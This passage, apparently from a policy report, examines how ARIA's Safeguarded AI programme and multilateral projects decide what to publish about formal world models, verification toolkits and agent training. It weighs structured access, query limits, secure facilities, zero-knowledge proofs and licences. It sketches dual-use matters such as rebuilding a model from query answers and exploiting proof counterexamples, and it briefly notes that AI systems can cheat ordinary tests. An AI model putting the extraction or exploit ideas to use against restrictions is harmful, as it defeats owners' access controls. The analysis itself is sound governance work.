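Scientists from rival countries have agreed on some research priorities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a meeting that April with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, and Dalrymple was among the contributors. It identifies "areas of mutual interest", including some verification methods, in which competitors gain by sharing results, much as Boeing and Airbus work together on aviation safety. The comparison works well for a checker but is less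 convincing for a training method, which is more like the wing designs that Boeing doesn't share with Airbus.

The main follow-up was a second meeting in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, and calls for more information sharing and joint research. It is an updated agenda rather than a joint project. Agreeing on what to study is much easier than building a shared model that each side's engineers have audited, so the agreement doesn't show that such a model is achievable.

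Britain's programme has also been cautious about partners. In the later edition of his thesis, Dalrymple proposes joint workshops, research visits and working groups, particularly with countries exempt from ATAS, the British security check on foreign researchers in sensitive subjects. These partnerships could improve the models, but the game between rivals depends on trust from countries outside that group, such as China.

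### Secrecy and power

A consortium that keeps its world models private decides who may use them. If agents trained in those models turn out to be very valuable, its members could gain a great deal of power, and outsiders would struggle to notice abuses or honest mistakes. Shevlane and Dafoe list civilian control of science among the benefits that their security analysis leaves out. They also point out that the public can't hold AI labs to account without knowing something about what the labs are working on.

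In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom says that openness about safety methods and goals is probably good. He is more worried about sharing source code and scientific results, because it could make the race so close that nobody can win while using a safety method that takes extra time. Formal guarantees take extra time, so a project that publishes everything could make its own approach harder to use without falling behind.

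Another reply to the worry about power is that publication, as with Lean, would most help groups that can already pay for large-scale training. A project may spread benefits more widely by giving poorer countries access to certified agents, or a share of the income, than by giving everyone the files.

The worry about hidden errors is harder to answer. A consortium can publish its specifications and its list of members, but the public still has to trust that the models are accurate. Partners can check the models on the public's behalf only if some of them would gain from exposing a mistake, as a rival government or an insurer might, and if the agreement lets them publish what they find.

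## How did the UK's Safeguarded AI programme decide what to publish?

Safeguarded AI is probably the best-documented attempt to decide in advance which parts of such a project to publish. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Parliament created to fund ambitious research, has committed £59m to it. In early 2024 Dalrymple, the programme's first director, divided the work into public, secret and proprietary parts. Less than two years later, ARIA cancelled the secret part and moved its funding to the public part.

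### Public tools, secret training methods, private products

The public part was the modelling language, the software for storing and editing world models, and the checker. In the first thesis, Dalrymple wanted researchers to do this work in the open by default and release their code under permissive licences, which allow anyone to reuse it, even commercially. They could patent their work only if they pledged not to use the patents offensively. He expected the tools to spread faster if they were open, and he thought countries would find it harder to check one another's certificates if many different owners held private rights to the tools.

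The secret part was the machine learning work on AI systems that draft world models, search for certificates and train policies by the three routes described earlier. Staff would work in a secure environment under strict confidentiality agreements. Dalrymple preferred trade secrets to patents, presumably because a patent has to explain how the invention works. He wanted secrecy because success would "substantially facilitate AI misuse in addition to reducing the risk of AI accidents". The results therefore must not spread irreversibly, at least at first. The organisation doing the work would have to review every possible release, including licences to the programme's own application teams.

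Those teams made up the proprietary part. They would use the tools and trained systems to build products for a particular industry, such as electricity or logistics, and would own the results.

Dalrymple's reason for secrecy is the risk of misuse. A method that makes an agent meet any specification would also work for the specification "keep this city without power for a week". His argument doesn't cover acceleration, and he lists faster adoption of the public tools only as an advantage.

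The intellectual-property rules also gave ownership of domain models, such as a detailed model of a grid, to whoever wrote them. The owner could sell the model, keep it private or post it online, and didn't have to consider first how else people might use it. A company would probably keep a valuable model private. That would incidentally limit the acceleration of AI capabilities, but it would also stop outsiders from inspecting the model's assumptions.

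Dalrymple originally put the work on release decisions in the secret part of the programme, as a "sociotechnical gate" where groups of stakeholders would decide whether to deploy or publish something. In the August 2024 edition, he moved this work to the public part and expected several academic groups to study it in open-access papers. ARIA later wanted the same academic groups to look for weaknesses in the secret organisation's own release process. This seems sensible, because an organisation that decides alone when to release its own inventions has a conflict of interest.

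### The search for one secure organisation

ARIA wanted to give one organisation an £18m grant to do all the machine-learning work. Its *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest* told possible founders that much of the research would not be public by default, although ARIA hoped the organisation would share whatever foreign partners needed to keep their systems compatible and safe.

The formal competition had two phases. In the April 2025 call, ARIA offered £1m in total for up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. ARIA repeated the concern about misuse and described the planned capabilities as potentially dual-use, meaning people could use them for good or harm. It also reserved the right to give the £18m to nobody.

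The full application for ARIA's June 2025 call was mostly about governance, with up to 40 pages of answers about the organisation and up to 10 about the technical plan. The organisation had to be in the UK and have a board whose only mission was to ensure that decisions about its technology, including decisions to release algorithms, models or code, served humanity. For-profit companies couldn't run it and universities couldn't host it directly, because ARIA didn't expect either to meet its standards of governance and security. Applicants also needed promises of at least £3.6m from other funders, equal to a fifth of ARIA's grant.

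A company could still take part by setting up an affiliated non-profit with a separate board and legal structure. The two could share branding and staff, and the company could provide money. This gave the company an obvious way to influence the non-profit, since £18m is a small budget for frontier AI and the non-profit might have come to depend on its parent for computing power. ARIA evidently saw this risk, because it asked applicants how they would get enough computing power without compromising their governance, and how they would stop inventions from leaving through a spin-off, a restructuring or an exclusive licence.

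Some rules had become looser since the first thesis. In 2024 the board had to ensure that the expected benefits of AI "substantially exceed the risks". That threshold is vague, but the 2025 wording about serving humanity sets none. Dalrymple had also recommended trade secrets, whereas the June call let applicants propose what to patent, keep secret or give away.

ARIA's limits on foreign collaboration were mostly about location. Researchers from abroad could apply if they were willing to move to the UK, and ARIA wanted most of the work and spending to stay there. It asked applicants about workshops, visits and information sharing with countries exempt from the ATAS security check, and it wanted partnerships only where they fitted the organisation's mission. ARIA didn't forbid cooperation with other countries, but an organisation that kept its algorithms secret could have shared very little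 with a rival such as China.

One question in the application was nearly about acceleration. Applicants had to choose measures of technical progress and predict how these would change over two years, both because of their own work and because AI was improving anyway. ARIA presumably wanted to know what its funding would achieve, but the difference between the two forecasts would also show how much sooner a capability would arrive because of the programme.

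### Why ARIA cancelled the machine-learning work

Within months, Dalrymple concluded that the organisation would add much less than he once thought. He explained why in an interview published on 28 November, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Over the previous year, every leading AI model had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, showed the same pattern. He now expected many of the capabilities he had planned to fund to "come online soon by default". When he told colleagues that ARIA would probably choose no one, the chief technology officer suggested stopping at once, and the chief executive agreed.

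In terms of the earlier formula, Dalrymple had decided that *e*, the time until someone else produces an equivalent, was now short. If he was right, a secret team would have gained little lead over the rest of the field, and publishing its results would have done little to speed up AI capabilities.

The evidence for this is stronger for some capabilities than for others. AI systems did become very good at finding proofs, as the PutnamBench scores show. They have also improved at writing verified software. In its May 2026 call for cybersecurity projects, ARIA cites a benchmark by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues (2025), in which off-the-shelf language models had to write programs and their proofs from formal specifications alone. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language for verified software, but only 27% of those in Lean.

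The METR data that accompany Dalrymple's interview are about software work, which is a different problem from training a certified controller for a power grid. In 2026, the published methods for certifying controllers still worked mainly on systems with a few state variables. AI companies may therefore provide the proof-finding by default but not the training methods, which were the part of the secret work most useful for building agents.

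Cancellation also meant nobody tested the release process. The organisation never existed, so no board had to decide whether to publish a training method. We therefore can't learn from the programme whether such a board would resist pressure from funders or staff. If Dalrymple was right about default progress, AI companies will develop many of the same capabilities anyway and decide what to release under their own rules.

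Early in 2026 ARIA also dropped the next round of funding for applications in physical systems such as energy. It had wanted these projects to demonstrate a safer way to offer advanced AI, by giving customers narrow systems with guarantees instead of access to a general chatbot. ARIA says on the programme's web page that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available".

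If that's true, it also weakens the original case for secrecy, because hiding a method achieves less when people can get equally dangerous AI elsewhere. But ARIA gives no examples, and "openly available" could mean either that people can download the models or that companies sell access to them. A company that sells access can refuse harmful requests and close accounts, but nobody can recall downloaded weights. Secrecy would be nearly pointless only if the dangerous models were available for download.

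### A new thesis and a confusing change of labels

By May 2026 Dalrymple had become a technical adviser. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, took over as director and wrote the second thesis. She repeats the point about fast progress and adds that an international agreement to use AI only with this kind of safeguard had become less likely. The programme would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

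The £18m went to the public tools, a large increase in their funding. ARIA had earlier expected to spend £14.2m on the teams building the tools' software and user interfaces, according to *ARIA*, Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice for those teams.

ARIA has used the label "TA2", short for Technical Area 2, for two kinds of work. It means machine learning in the first thesis and the 2025 calls, but applications in the second thesis and the 2026 cybersecurity call. So ARIA was referring to machine learning when it wrote in 2025 that TA2 work must happen in a secure environment, and to applications when it wrote in 2026 that TA2 teams might sell their products. The table shows what happened to each kind of work.

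| Work | First thesis | Second thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling language, software and checker | TA1, public | TA1, public |
| AI that drafts world models | TA2, secret and specially trained | General AI agents, using public TA1 tools |
| AI that searches for certificates | TA2, secret and specially trained | General AI agents, using public TA1 tools |
| Methods for training certifiable policies | TA2, secret | Cancelled as a separate area |
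| Products for particular industries | TA3, proprietary | TA2, with proprietary or sensitive parts where needed |

The case for openness also changed. Dalrymple had favoured openness mainly because it would speed up adoption. He had also wanted countries to be able to verify one another's AI systems, but that was becoming less likely. Ammann favours openness because it lets people reuse the tools, examine them and build a community around them. She expects the most important applications to come from other people after the programme ends in 2027. These are good reasons to publish a checker, but the consequences are harder to predict because ARIA won't choose who builds those applications.

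### Does the open toolkit carry the old risk?

Ammann wants the toolkit to let "fleets of AI agents" produce formally verified work faster and at a larger scale than anyone has before. Each agent would have its own copy of a shared database of models and proofs, so they could try different ideas at once. A fast checker would accept or reject each attempt. If a certificate failed, the software would find a counterexample for the agents to use in their next round of search.

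This also describes a training environment fairly well. AlphaProof learned in much the same way, by proposing steps in Lean and getting exact responses. In the November interview, Dalrymple said that AI companies were eager for hard new tasks to train their next models on, and that ARIA would release the toolkit as open source so that they could use it to "advance formal reasoning capabilities". He added that a trusted kernel is much harder for an AI system to cheat than ordinary software tests are. He called the arrangement a "win-win" because models that were better at proofs would make the tools more valuable.

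ARIA expects the toolkit to advance one AI capability, formal reasoning, and welcomes this. Whether that is wise depends on how people use it. A defender can use it to prove that no message from the internet will crash a program. But if the proof fails, the counterexample may be a message that does crash the program, which an attacker could use.

ARIA answers in the cybersecurity call that defenders gain more in the long run. At present, defenders have to secure every way into a system, while an attacker needs only one chain of flaws. If engineers prove that a program always stays within a good specification, the attacker has no flaws left to find in it. ARIA accepts that AI is making attacks easier, but argues that the same AI can quickly find proofs that a small checker can confirm.

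That argument applies only to what ARIA calls "pure cyber", attacks that work by sending data to running code, which it estimates account for 30–40% of the cost of all cyberattacks. Deceiving staff or tampering with a supplier would still work. Proofs also protect only the software that someone has verified. The seL4 operating-system kernel took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. Even if AI greatly reduces that effort, most software will have no proof for years, and attackers could use the toolkit to search the unverified software for flaws.

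Attackers may not need the toolkit, though. One of ARIA's examples is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, while ARIA was still building its tools. A tool for formal proofs might add little to what attackers can already do with such a model.

The toolkit also lacks trained weights and a recipe for making a powerful agent meet any specification, the most sensitive things that Dalrymple wanted to keep secret in 2024. It makes such a recipe easier to develop, but someone who downloads it still has to do that work. The first thesis relied on secret, specially trained AI to draft world models and find certificates, but people can now buy a general model with much of that ability, and ARIA is making public tools to get more out of it. Some of the risk has therefore moved from the secret part to the public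 one, although AI companies have contributed more to this shift than ARIA has.

The original division was also less clear-cut than it looked. Even in the first thesis, the public software included an interface through which a training program could submit a neural network and get back counterexamples or useful error messages. The public part also funds theory that helps with training, including a project led by Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham on supermartingale certificates, the kind of falling danger score that Žikelić and colleagues trained together with a policy. Better certificates could help anyone who trains controllers that way.

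The toolkit would probably speed up AI capabilities by a modest amount. AI companies can already use Lean as an exact checker for mathematics and software, so the toolkit would add most for systems that combine software with physical equipment and random events. A company that badly wanted a training environment for such systems could also build its own. If that took a year and adapting ARIA's took three months, the release would save at most nine months on that one environment. It would save much less time on the company's next general model, which would also learn from many other environments.

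Ammann doesn't assess any of this in the second thesis. The warning about misuse disappeared along with the secret work, and she doesn't ask whether the larger toolkit needs its own. She comes closest in a passage on "stewardship", where she asks how institutions can keep such technology accountable and how to ensure that its downsides are actively reduced "rather than left as externalities". But these are research questions, and ARIA hasn't made the code's release depend on the answers, so people may copy the toolkit long before anyone has found them.

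ARIA could test fairly cheaply whether the concern is serious. Before each major release, it could train one copy of a small model in the toolkit and another in Lean, then compare how much each improves on unrelated problems. It could also have its security testers try the toolkit on ordinary unverified programs, to see whether it finds exploitable flaws faster than the tools attackers already have.

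Outside critics have mostly asked whether the approach can work at all, rather than what ARIA should publish. On LessWrong, for example, readers doubted that anyone could model chemistry or certify a robot factory. Kolly did address publication, writing that the world models probably shouldn't be public. But he wrote that before ARIA's publication rules existed, and those rules left decisions about domain models to their owners anyway.

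ARIA's argument that the capabilities would arrive by default resembles the excuse that Shevlane and Dafoe reject, that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. ARIA used the argument to stop funding some research, which doesn't speed up AI capabilities. The argument would be weaker as a reason to release the toolkit, because ARIA is expanding the toolkit to provide something that AI companies don't yet have.

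### What ARIA had released by late 2026

In October 2026 ARIA said it was still building and testing the toolkit. Under the 2025 timetable, the theorists were due to hand over a full description of the modelling language in September 2026 and the software teams were to finish about a year later, though the larger scope may have changed those dates. Because the toolkit is unfinished, nobody can yet measure how it affects AI training or cybersecurity, and ARIA still has time to assess the risks before it releases a complete version.

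A team led by HASH, a start-up, was further along with its domain modelling. It interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply business, built a library and mathematical models of how drugs get from factories to patients, and is now working with industrial partners. Under the first thesis's rules, the models belong to their makers, and a firm that hopes to sell a product has little reason to give competitors a free training environment.

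By October ARIA had also chosen eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. They draw on a £20m fund, and by mid-November ARIA was taking further applications on a rolling basis. The teams don't have to wait for the toolkit, and in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* the programme invites them to use "whatever AI and tooling you can get your hands on". Each eight-week cycle consists of six weeks of building, one week in which an independent team attacks the result, and one week of review.

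Those attacks also create a small publication problem. Each time, the attacking team has to send the builders and programme staff a detailed report, with enough material for others to reproduce any attack that succeeds. ARIA hopes that the finished components will end up in widely used systems, so publishing a report before the builders had fixed the flaw would give outsiders a working attack. A short delay is enough here, because software is easy to update.

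The cancellation also left the public code without a long-term maintainer. ARIA had planned for the secret machine-learning organisation to take over maintenance in autumn 2027. Ammann now lists the toolkit's maintenance and governance among the programme's open questions. Whoever takes over will decide what goes into later versions, including any features that would make the toolkit better for training AI agents.

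## Can access be restricted without ending the collaboration?

ARIA wanted to keep its most sensitive work inside one British organisation. A multilateral project can't do the same with its world models, because engineers from several countries have to inspect them. But it can still choose what to give those engineers, such as a copy of the model, answers to questions about it, a visit to a secure site where they can read it, or only a proof that an agent has passed the check.

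Most such arrangements are called structured access, after Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022). Software is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use, so a developer can let people use it over the internet without giving them a copy. This requires limits on who may use the system and for what, as well as controls that stop users from modifying it or building their own version without those limits. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was an early example. Approved users could send it text, and OpenAI could monitor their use and block anyone who broke the rules.

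Shevlane thinks that publishing a technology with one piece missing rarely works. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT produced offensive text, so they released the model without the code that generates its replies. Only people who found a substitute for the code online could use the chatbot. A formal world model with some rules removed would have a similar problem, because partners couldn't audit it properly but an outsider could fill the gaps with guesses and train agents in it.

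Structured access suits a chatbot better than a formal world model, though. Most chatbot users want only answers, whereas an auditor wants to read the world model's rules, which the owner is trying to keep private. The table lists four arrangements from most to least open.

| Arrangement | Who can audit the domain model | Who can train agents in it | How it could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the language and checker, and give only partners the domain models | Partners, in full | Any partner | A partner loses or passes on its copy |
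| Answer queries about a model that stays on the owner's computers | Users, but only by testing it | The owner, and perhaps determined users | Users rebuild it from the answers |
| Admit vetted researchers to a secure facility | The researchers, in full | The owner | Visitors remember parts or smuggle them out |
| Share only certificates, with zero-knowledge proofs | Nobody outside the owner's team | The owner | The certificate gives away details |

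### Public tools and private models

The most open arrangement keeps the main benefits of publishing the tools, but it protects the domain models only from outsiders. A partner with a copy can train agents on its own computers, and the others couldn't detect this. Their agreement could forbid it, but they would have to trust each other to comply, and rivals have little trust in each other. The owner could avoid this problem by giving nobody a copy, but then a certificate would mean little to the others, since they couldn't check the model behind it.

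### Would a query limit stop people from training?

Under the next arrangement, a user sends the owner's computer a state and an action and gets back the resulting state. The owner can limit how many queries each user makes, which Shevlane suggests as a defence against people who try to copy a system by collecting its answers.

A query limit can separate auditing from training only if auditing takes far fewer queries than training. Lehrach and colleagues trained their game-playing agents for 10 million simulated steps, and Kresse and colleagues ran STLGym on their cruise-control task for 200,000. Some audits need far fewer. For example, checking whether a model predicts a year of hourly records from a chemical plant takes 8,760 queries, one for each hour. A limit of 10,000 would allow this audit and block both training runs, although 20 partners who pooled their limits would have enough for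 the shorter one.

Other audits need far more queries than training does. An auditor who tests an agent's safety by simulation needs about 3/*p* runs without harm to be 95% confident that the chance of harm in each run is below *p*. The battery specification from the start of this report allowed a risk of one in 100,000 per year, so the auditor would have to simulate 300,000 years without harm. If the battery agent acts once a minute, that is about 158 billion steps, almost 16,000 times as many as Lehrach and colleagues used for training. A query limit high enough for this audit would therefore not prevent training.

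With a certificate, the auditor needs fewer runs but has to trust that the owner ran the checker on the real model.

Limiting what leaves the owner's computers may work better. Shevlane suggests that researchers who study how a neural network works could upload their analysis program, and the developer could run it and send back the results. Auditors of a world model could submit a test in the same way, and the owner would run it for all 158 billion steps and return only the number of failures.

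The owner would have to make sure that the uploaded program didn't secretly train an agent and return its policy. Limiting the size of the results would help against large neural networks. AlphaProof's network, for example, would take up several gigabytes and wouldn't fit in a one-page report. But the best policy for the water tank, "pump at level 3", would fit, and small controllers for real machines might too.

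### Copying a model from its answers

A user who stays within the limit may still collect enough answers to build a copy of the world model, and can then train agents in it for as long as they like. The water tank has four levels below the overflow, and the pump can be on or off, so there are eight combinations. With 100 queries for each, or 800 in total, the user can estimate the chance of a rise in each case to within about 10 percentage points. An agent trained with a slightly wrong estimate still learns to pump at level 3. If the service returns probabilities instead of one random outcome per query, eight queries are enough.

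Nobody could copy a large model this way, one state at a time, because it has too many states. A plant with 20 measurements that each take 10 values, for example, has 10²⁰. The user would have to work out the rules from a small sample, perhaps with help from textbooks and a language model. Gemini, which was also given the rules in English, managed this for several simple games but not for gin rummy. It is unclear how well this would work for a chemical plant.

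The copy would probably lack rare rules, such as the tie-break rule in Aguilar Martín's board game, but could still be good enough for training. An auditor is looking for those rare rules and can't read them through a query service. A strict query limit may therefore obstruct auditors more than it obstructs people who want to train agents.

The owner can also monitor queries and close suspicious accounts. Closing an account ends any training that depends on the service, but it does not help once a user has a copy.

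### How Google widened access to Genie

Google has already released a world model in stages. Google DeepMind (2025) announced Genie 3, a learned model that generates explorable worlds, but gave access only to "a small cohort of academics and creators" and presented this as a response to new safety risks. Sessions could last a few minutes. According to Google's *Project Genie*, the company then worked with trusted testers from several industries. In January 2026 it opened access to US adults who subscribed to its AI Ultra plan, but cut sessions to 60 seconds, as The Decoder's *Google Deepmind opens Project Genie to US Gemini subscribers* reports. In November, Rivas and Kumar (2026) announced in *Genie 4 is now available* that eligible subscribers could use the next version too.

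Genie's short sessions make it a poor place for outsiders to train agents, whether or not Google intended that. If an agent acted once a second, 10 million steps would take about 167,000 sessions. Yet The Decoder describes training AI agents as the long-term goal of such models. The public can explore Genie's worlds, but Google can also put its own agents in them, as it did with SIMA 2.

Genie shows that an owner can widen access step by step without giving anyone a copy of the model. Genie is weaker evidence about collaboration, because it has no written rules to audit and its users aren't trying to verify anything. Google also has a reason to widen access because it sells subscriptions. A consortium worried about misuse might have no such reason and could leave its first restrictions in place for years.

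### How secure would a facility have to be?

In a secure facility, partners' engineers can read every rule and run as many tests as they like on offline computers, but they leave without a copy. This is much better for auditing than a query service, and visitors can't easily train an agent there and take it with them.

The protection a facility needs depends on who might try to steal the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, defines five security levels. Each should stop attackers with roughly the resources in the table.

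| Security level | Attackers it should stop | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups, and insiders with fewer resources but more access | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state-backed groups, in most of their operations | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million |
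| 5 | The most capable states, in most of their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

Even at level 5, the claim is only that the defences could plausibly work. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt at detailed requirements for that level.

These levels were for trained weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends them to the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, and concludes that ideas are harder to protect than weights. A developer can keep weights on a few servers and ban them from laptops, as level 2 already requires. An idea may be in code, documents, slides and the heads of everyone who uses it, and some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to leak in an overheard phone call. The paper adds six ways of stealing ideas, such as looking over someone's shoulder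 and drawing out a secret in conversation, to the 38 ways of stealing weights. Some of the 44 are feasible even for amateurs, because they exploit mistakes by staff.

A stolen idea is also sometimes useful for longer than stolen model weights. A thief can use the weights at once. Using a stolen training method takes computing power and skilled engineers, but the thief can apply it to every later model.

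By this standard, a domain model falls between weights and ideas. Like weights, it is a file that can stay on one server. But 10,000 rules of 100 characters each would take only a megabyte, thousands of times less than AlphaProof's network, so a thief could hide the file on almost any device. A visitor could also remember small parts of it, such as a grid's weak points. A training method is purely an idea, so a facility that admits many visitors would protect it poorly.

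The stricter levels would also make collaboration difficult. To protect ideas, level 3 bans personal devices from AI research and divides secrets into compartments. Level 4 adds shielded rooms and strict rules on foreign travel, and requires staff to report relationships. Level 5 calls for security-cleared staff, on-site living quarters and no remote work. It also forbids anyone from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. This last rule would be awkward for world models, because someone has to check that the grid model uses the epidemic model correctly.

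International projects have a more basic problem with levels 4 and 5, because the attackers at these levels are mostly states, and some of those states may be partners. A facility that is supposed to keep out a foreign intelligence service would have to admit engineers chosen by that service's government. The project would do better to treat visiting engineers as possible insider threats, let them see only models that their governments have agreed to share, and design the rest of its security to keep everyone else out.

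The evidence for the higher levels for ideas is limited. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew mainly on 20 experts and a literature search, and the experts disagreed about physical security. Most of those from intelligence thought measures like shielded rooms were essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the cost. But the experts strongly agreed that people are the main weakness. A multilateral project has more people than a company and less control over whom it hires.

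### Proofs that keep the model secret

The least open arrangement uses a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. *Formal Verification of Zero-Knowledge Circuits* (2023) contrasts zero-knowledge proofs, which leave a tiny chance that the prover has cheated, with formal proofs, which establish a claim by logic alone.

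In *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking*, Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first method for proving that a secret system meets a public specification. For the water tank, the simpler of their two versions works roughly as follows. The owner makes a secret list of every change of level that can happen while the pump controller is running. The owner then computes and publishes a *commitment*, a short code that doesn't reveal the list but prevents the owner from later substituting a different one.

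The owner also publishes the certificate, which is the set of levels 0, 1, 2 and 3. Everyone can see that only a change from one of these levels to level 4 would break it. The owner then proves that the secret list contains no such change and that the tank doesn't start at level 4. The other side learns that the tank never overflows, but not how the pump or the rain behaves.

The method is still far from handling a national grid. The simpler version could handle about 4,000 states within two hours. A faster version reached about 2 million, but only for systems that linear rules can describe. A grid with 21 switches, each open or closed, has about 2 million states. The amount of computation the faster version needs depends on the number of rules rather than the number of states, so it might handle a much bigger grid with few rules, but real grids have many. The method also proves only that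 something must or can't happen, whereas specifications for AI agents usually limit the probability that something happens.

Secrecy isn't complete either, because the specification and the certificate are public. A certificate for a grid might list every safe combination of switches, and an attacker would try the missing ones. In the extreme case, a certificate could reveal the whole system. Berrang and colleagues leave it to users to choose certificates that don't reveal too much, and call the general problem open.

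Auditing is the bigger difficulty. A zero-knowledge proof can show that an agent is safe in a hidden world model, but not that the model is accurate. If the owner used a model of a power grid in which lines never fail, the proof would be valid but would give no assurance that the agent is safe on a real grid.

Combining two of the arrangements would solve much of this. Partners' engineers could read the real model in a secure facility, compute the commitment there and sign it. Their governments would then accept only proofs that refer to the signed commitment. The engineers would have to return whenever the model changed, but partners could check each new agent from abroad without taking a copy of the model home.

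### The price of keeping people out

Restricting access leaves fewer people who might notice a mistake, but each additional partner with a copy of the model could leak it. As an invented example, suppose each partner has a 10% chance of finding a particular error in the model and a 1% chance each year of leaking its copy, and that these chances are independent.

| Partners with a copy | Someone finds the error | Leak within one year | Leak within ten years |
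|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 5% | 39% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% | 87% |

More partners help a lot with finding the error, but with 20 of them a leak within ten years is likely. Partners do most of their reviewing in the first few months, while a copy can leak for as long as it exists. A project could therefore let 20 partners review the model at a secure site and allow only a few to keep copies.

Poorer institutions would find this harder than a download because they would have to pay for travel, wait for security clearance and do without their engineers for weeks. Running a secure query service is also expensive, and Shevlane notes that many academic labs may be unable to run one. He suggests a central organisation that would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who gets access. Wealthier members of a consortium could pay for this host and for visitors' costs. But a single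 break-in at the host might expose every model.

Whoever grants access gains power, and may use it to favour friends or avoid critics. Shevlane replies that publication doesn't spread power as widely as people assume. It gives everyone the freedom to use a technology but no say in how others use it, and those who already have money or authority may benefit most. He argues that when modern handcuffs became widely available, the power to arrest people stayed with the police. He would rather have governments or independent bodies set the rules for access.

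This is a good reply to people who think publishing everything would be democratic, but it doesn't help with a consortium that is accountable to nobody. Shevlane's solution depends on institutions that mostly don't exist yet. Until they do, letting each partner choose its own auditors would at least stop the owner from keeping critics out.

### Widening access later

The best argument for starting with restrictions is that a project can widen access later but can't take back information it has published. Shevlane adds that this matters most when people can't predict how others will use a technology, or when the danger depends on changing conditions, such as which other tools are available. A model of a chemical plant might be harmless today but become a useful training environment next year if someone publishes a better training method.

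As a precaution, OpenAI at first shared only the smaller versions of GPT-2, an earlier language model. Shevlane calls this an imprecise form of control, because the smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless tasks. A project that first published a coarse version of its grid model would be open to the same criticism.

Waiting has a cost too. Suppose there is a probability *q* that publishing a model would cause a loss *L*, and a year of restricted use would reveal the danger with probability *d*. If the year's delay costs *w* in missed corrections and unused benefits, waiting is worthwhile when

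*q* × *d* × *L* > *w*

For example, let *q* be 5%, *L* be 100 and *w* be 1. If there is a 50% chance that the danger would come to light during the year, waiting saves 2.5 on average and is worth it. If the chance is only 10%, waiting saves 0.5 and isn't. So the argument for starting with restrictions depends on how hard the project tries to find out what could go wrong. It could, for example, pay a team to try to train a powerful agent in the model, or to try to copy the model through the project's own query service.

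Access may also stay restricted even if the tests find nothing. The owner may want to keep its advantage, and officials rarely get into trouble for keeping something secret. The partners could agree at the start on a date when the model will become public unless most of them vote to keep it restricted.

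## Can a licence control what others do with a released model?

A project that publishes a world model, immediately or after a period of restricted access, can attach a licence setting the terms for its use. This is much cheaper than running a secure facility, but it doesn't physically stop anyone from breaking those terms. A licence works only if the owner has a legal right to enforce, notices the breach and can find the person responsible.

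### What can the owner license?

Copyright protects a particular text or program against copying, but anyone may use the ideas and facts in it. A patent can protect a method even against people who invent it independently. However, it applies only in the countries that granted it, and a mathematical formula alone can't be patented. A contract can cover things that nobody owns, but it binds only the people who accepted it.

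| Artefact | What copyright covers | What a patent might cover | How to avoid both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling language | The software and manual, but probably not the language itself | A technique in the software | Write other software for the same language |
| Equations and measurements | The text of the file | Nothing | Write the same facts in a new file |
| Training algorithm | The code | The method | Write new code, if there is no patent |
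| Trained weights | Possibly nothing | The method that produced them | Train another model on the outputs |

Copyright doesn't protect the facts in a domain model. Anyone can read in the water tank file that the pump lowers the level by 1 and write that in their own file. Rewriting a large plant model line by line is riskier, because copyright also covers translations. A cautious company would have one team list the facts and another write a program from the list, probably with a language model doing most of the work.

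Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that US copyright probably doesn't protect model weights, because an automated process creates them and they are purely functional. Formal world models may also be affected, because language models write the first draft in Dalrymple's plan, and copyright might cover only what human experts changed. European law has a separate right that protects investment in databases, and *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) argues that it could apply to weights. That right might suit a plant model full of expensive measurements even better.

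Copyright matters because it determines whom the owner can sue. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that terms in an open-source licence can be conditions of the permission to copy. Someone who breaks such a condition infringes copyright, even if they never signed anything. A term that isn't tied to copyright is a promise, which the owner can enforce only against whoever made it. According to Henderson and Lemley, some US courts won't enforce the promise if it forbids copying something copyright doesn't protect.

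A patent would be the best protection for a training method. But the first thesis allowed patents only with a pledge not to use them offensively, which would probably rule out suing someone for training an uncertified agent.

### What current licences forbid

Apache 2.0, a common permissive licence, lets anyone use, change and sell the software. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these broad rights leave no legal room for limits on use. Alibaba, for example, has a usage policy for its Qwen models but releases most of them under Apache 2.0, and the models' documentation doesn't mention the policy.

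Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) allow every use except a list of harmful ones. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, studied 308 licences made with an online generator, which requires 10 clauses and offers 15 optional ones. Users most often chose clauses against deception, lawbreaking and malware, and least often those about death or injury. Those choices suit chatbots, but the owner of a power-grid model would worry most about injury. Nearly half of the licences covered source code, so the format could also work for a formal world model.

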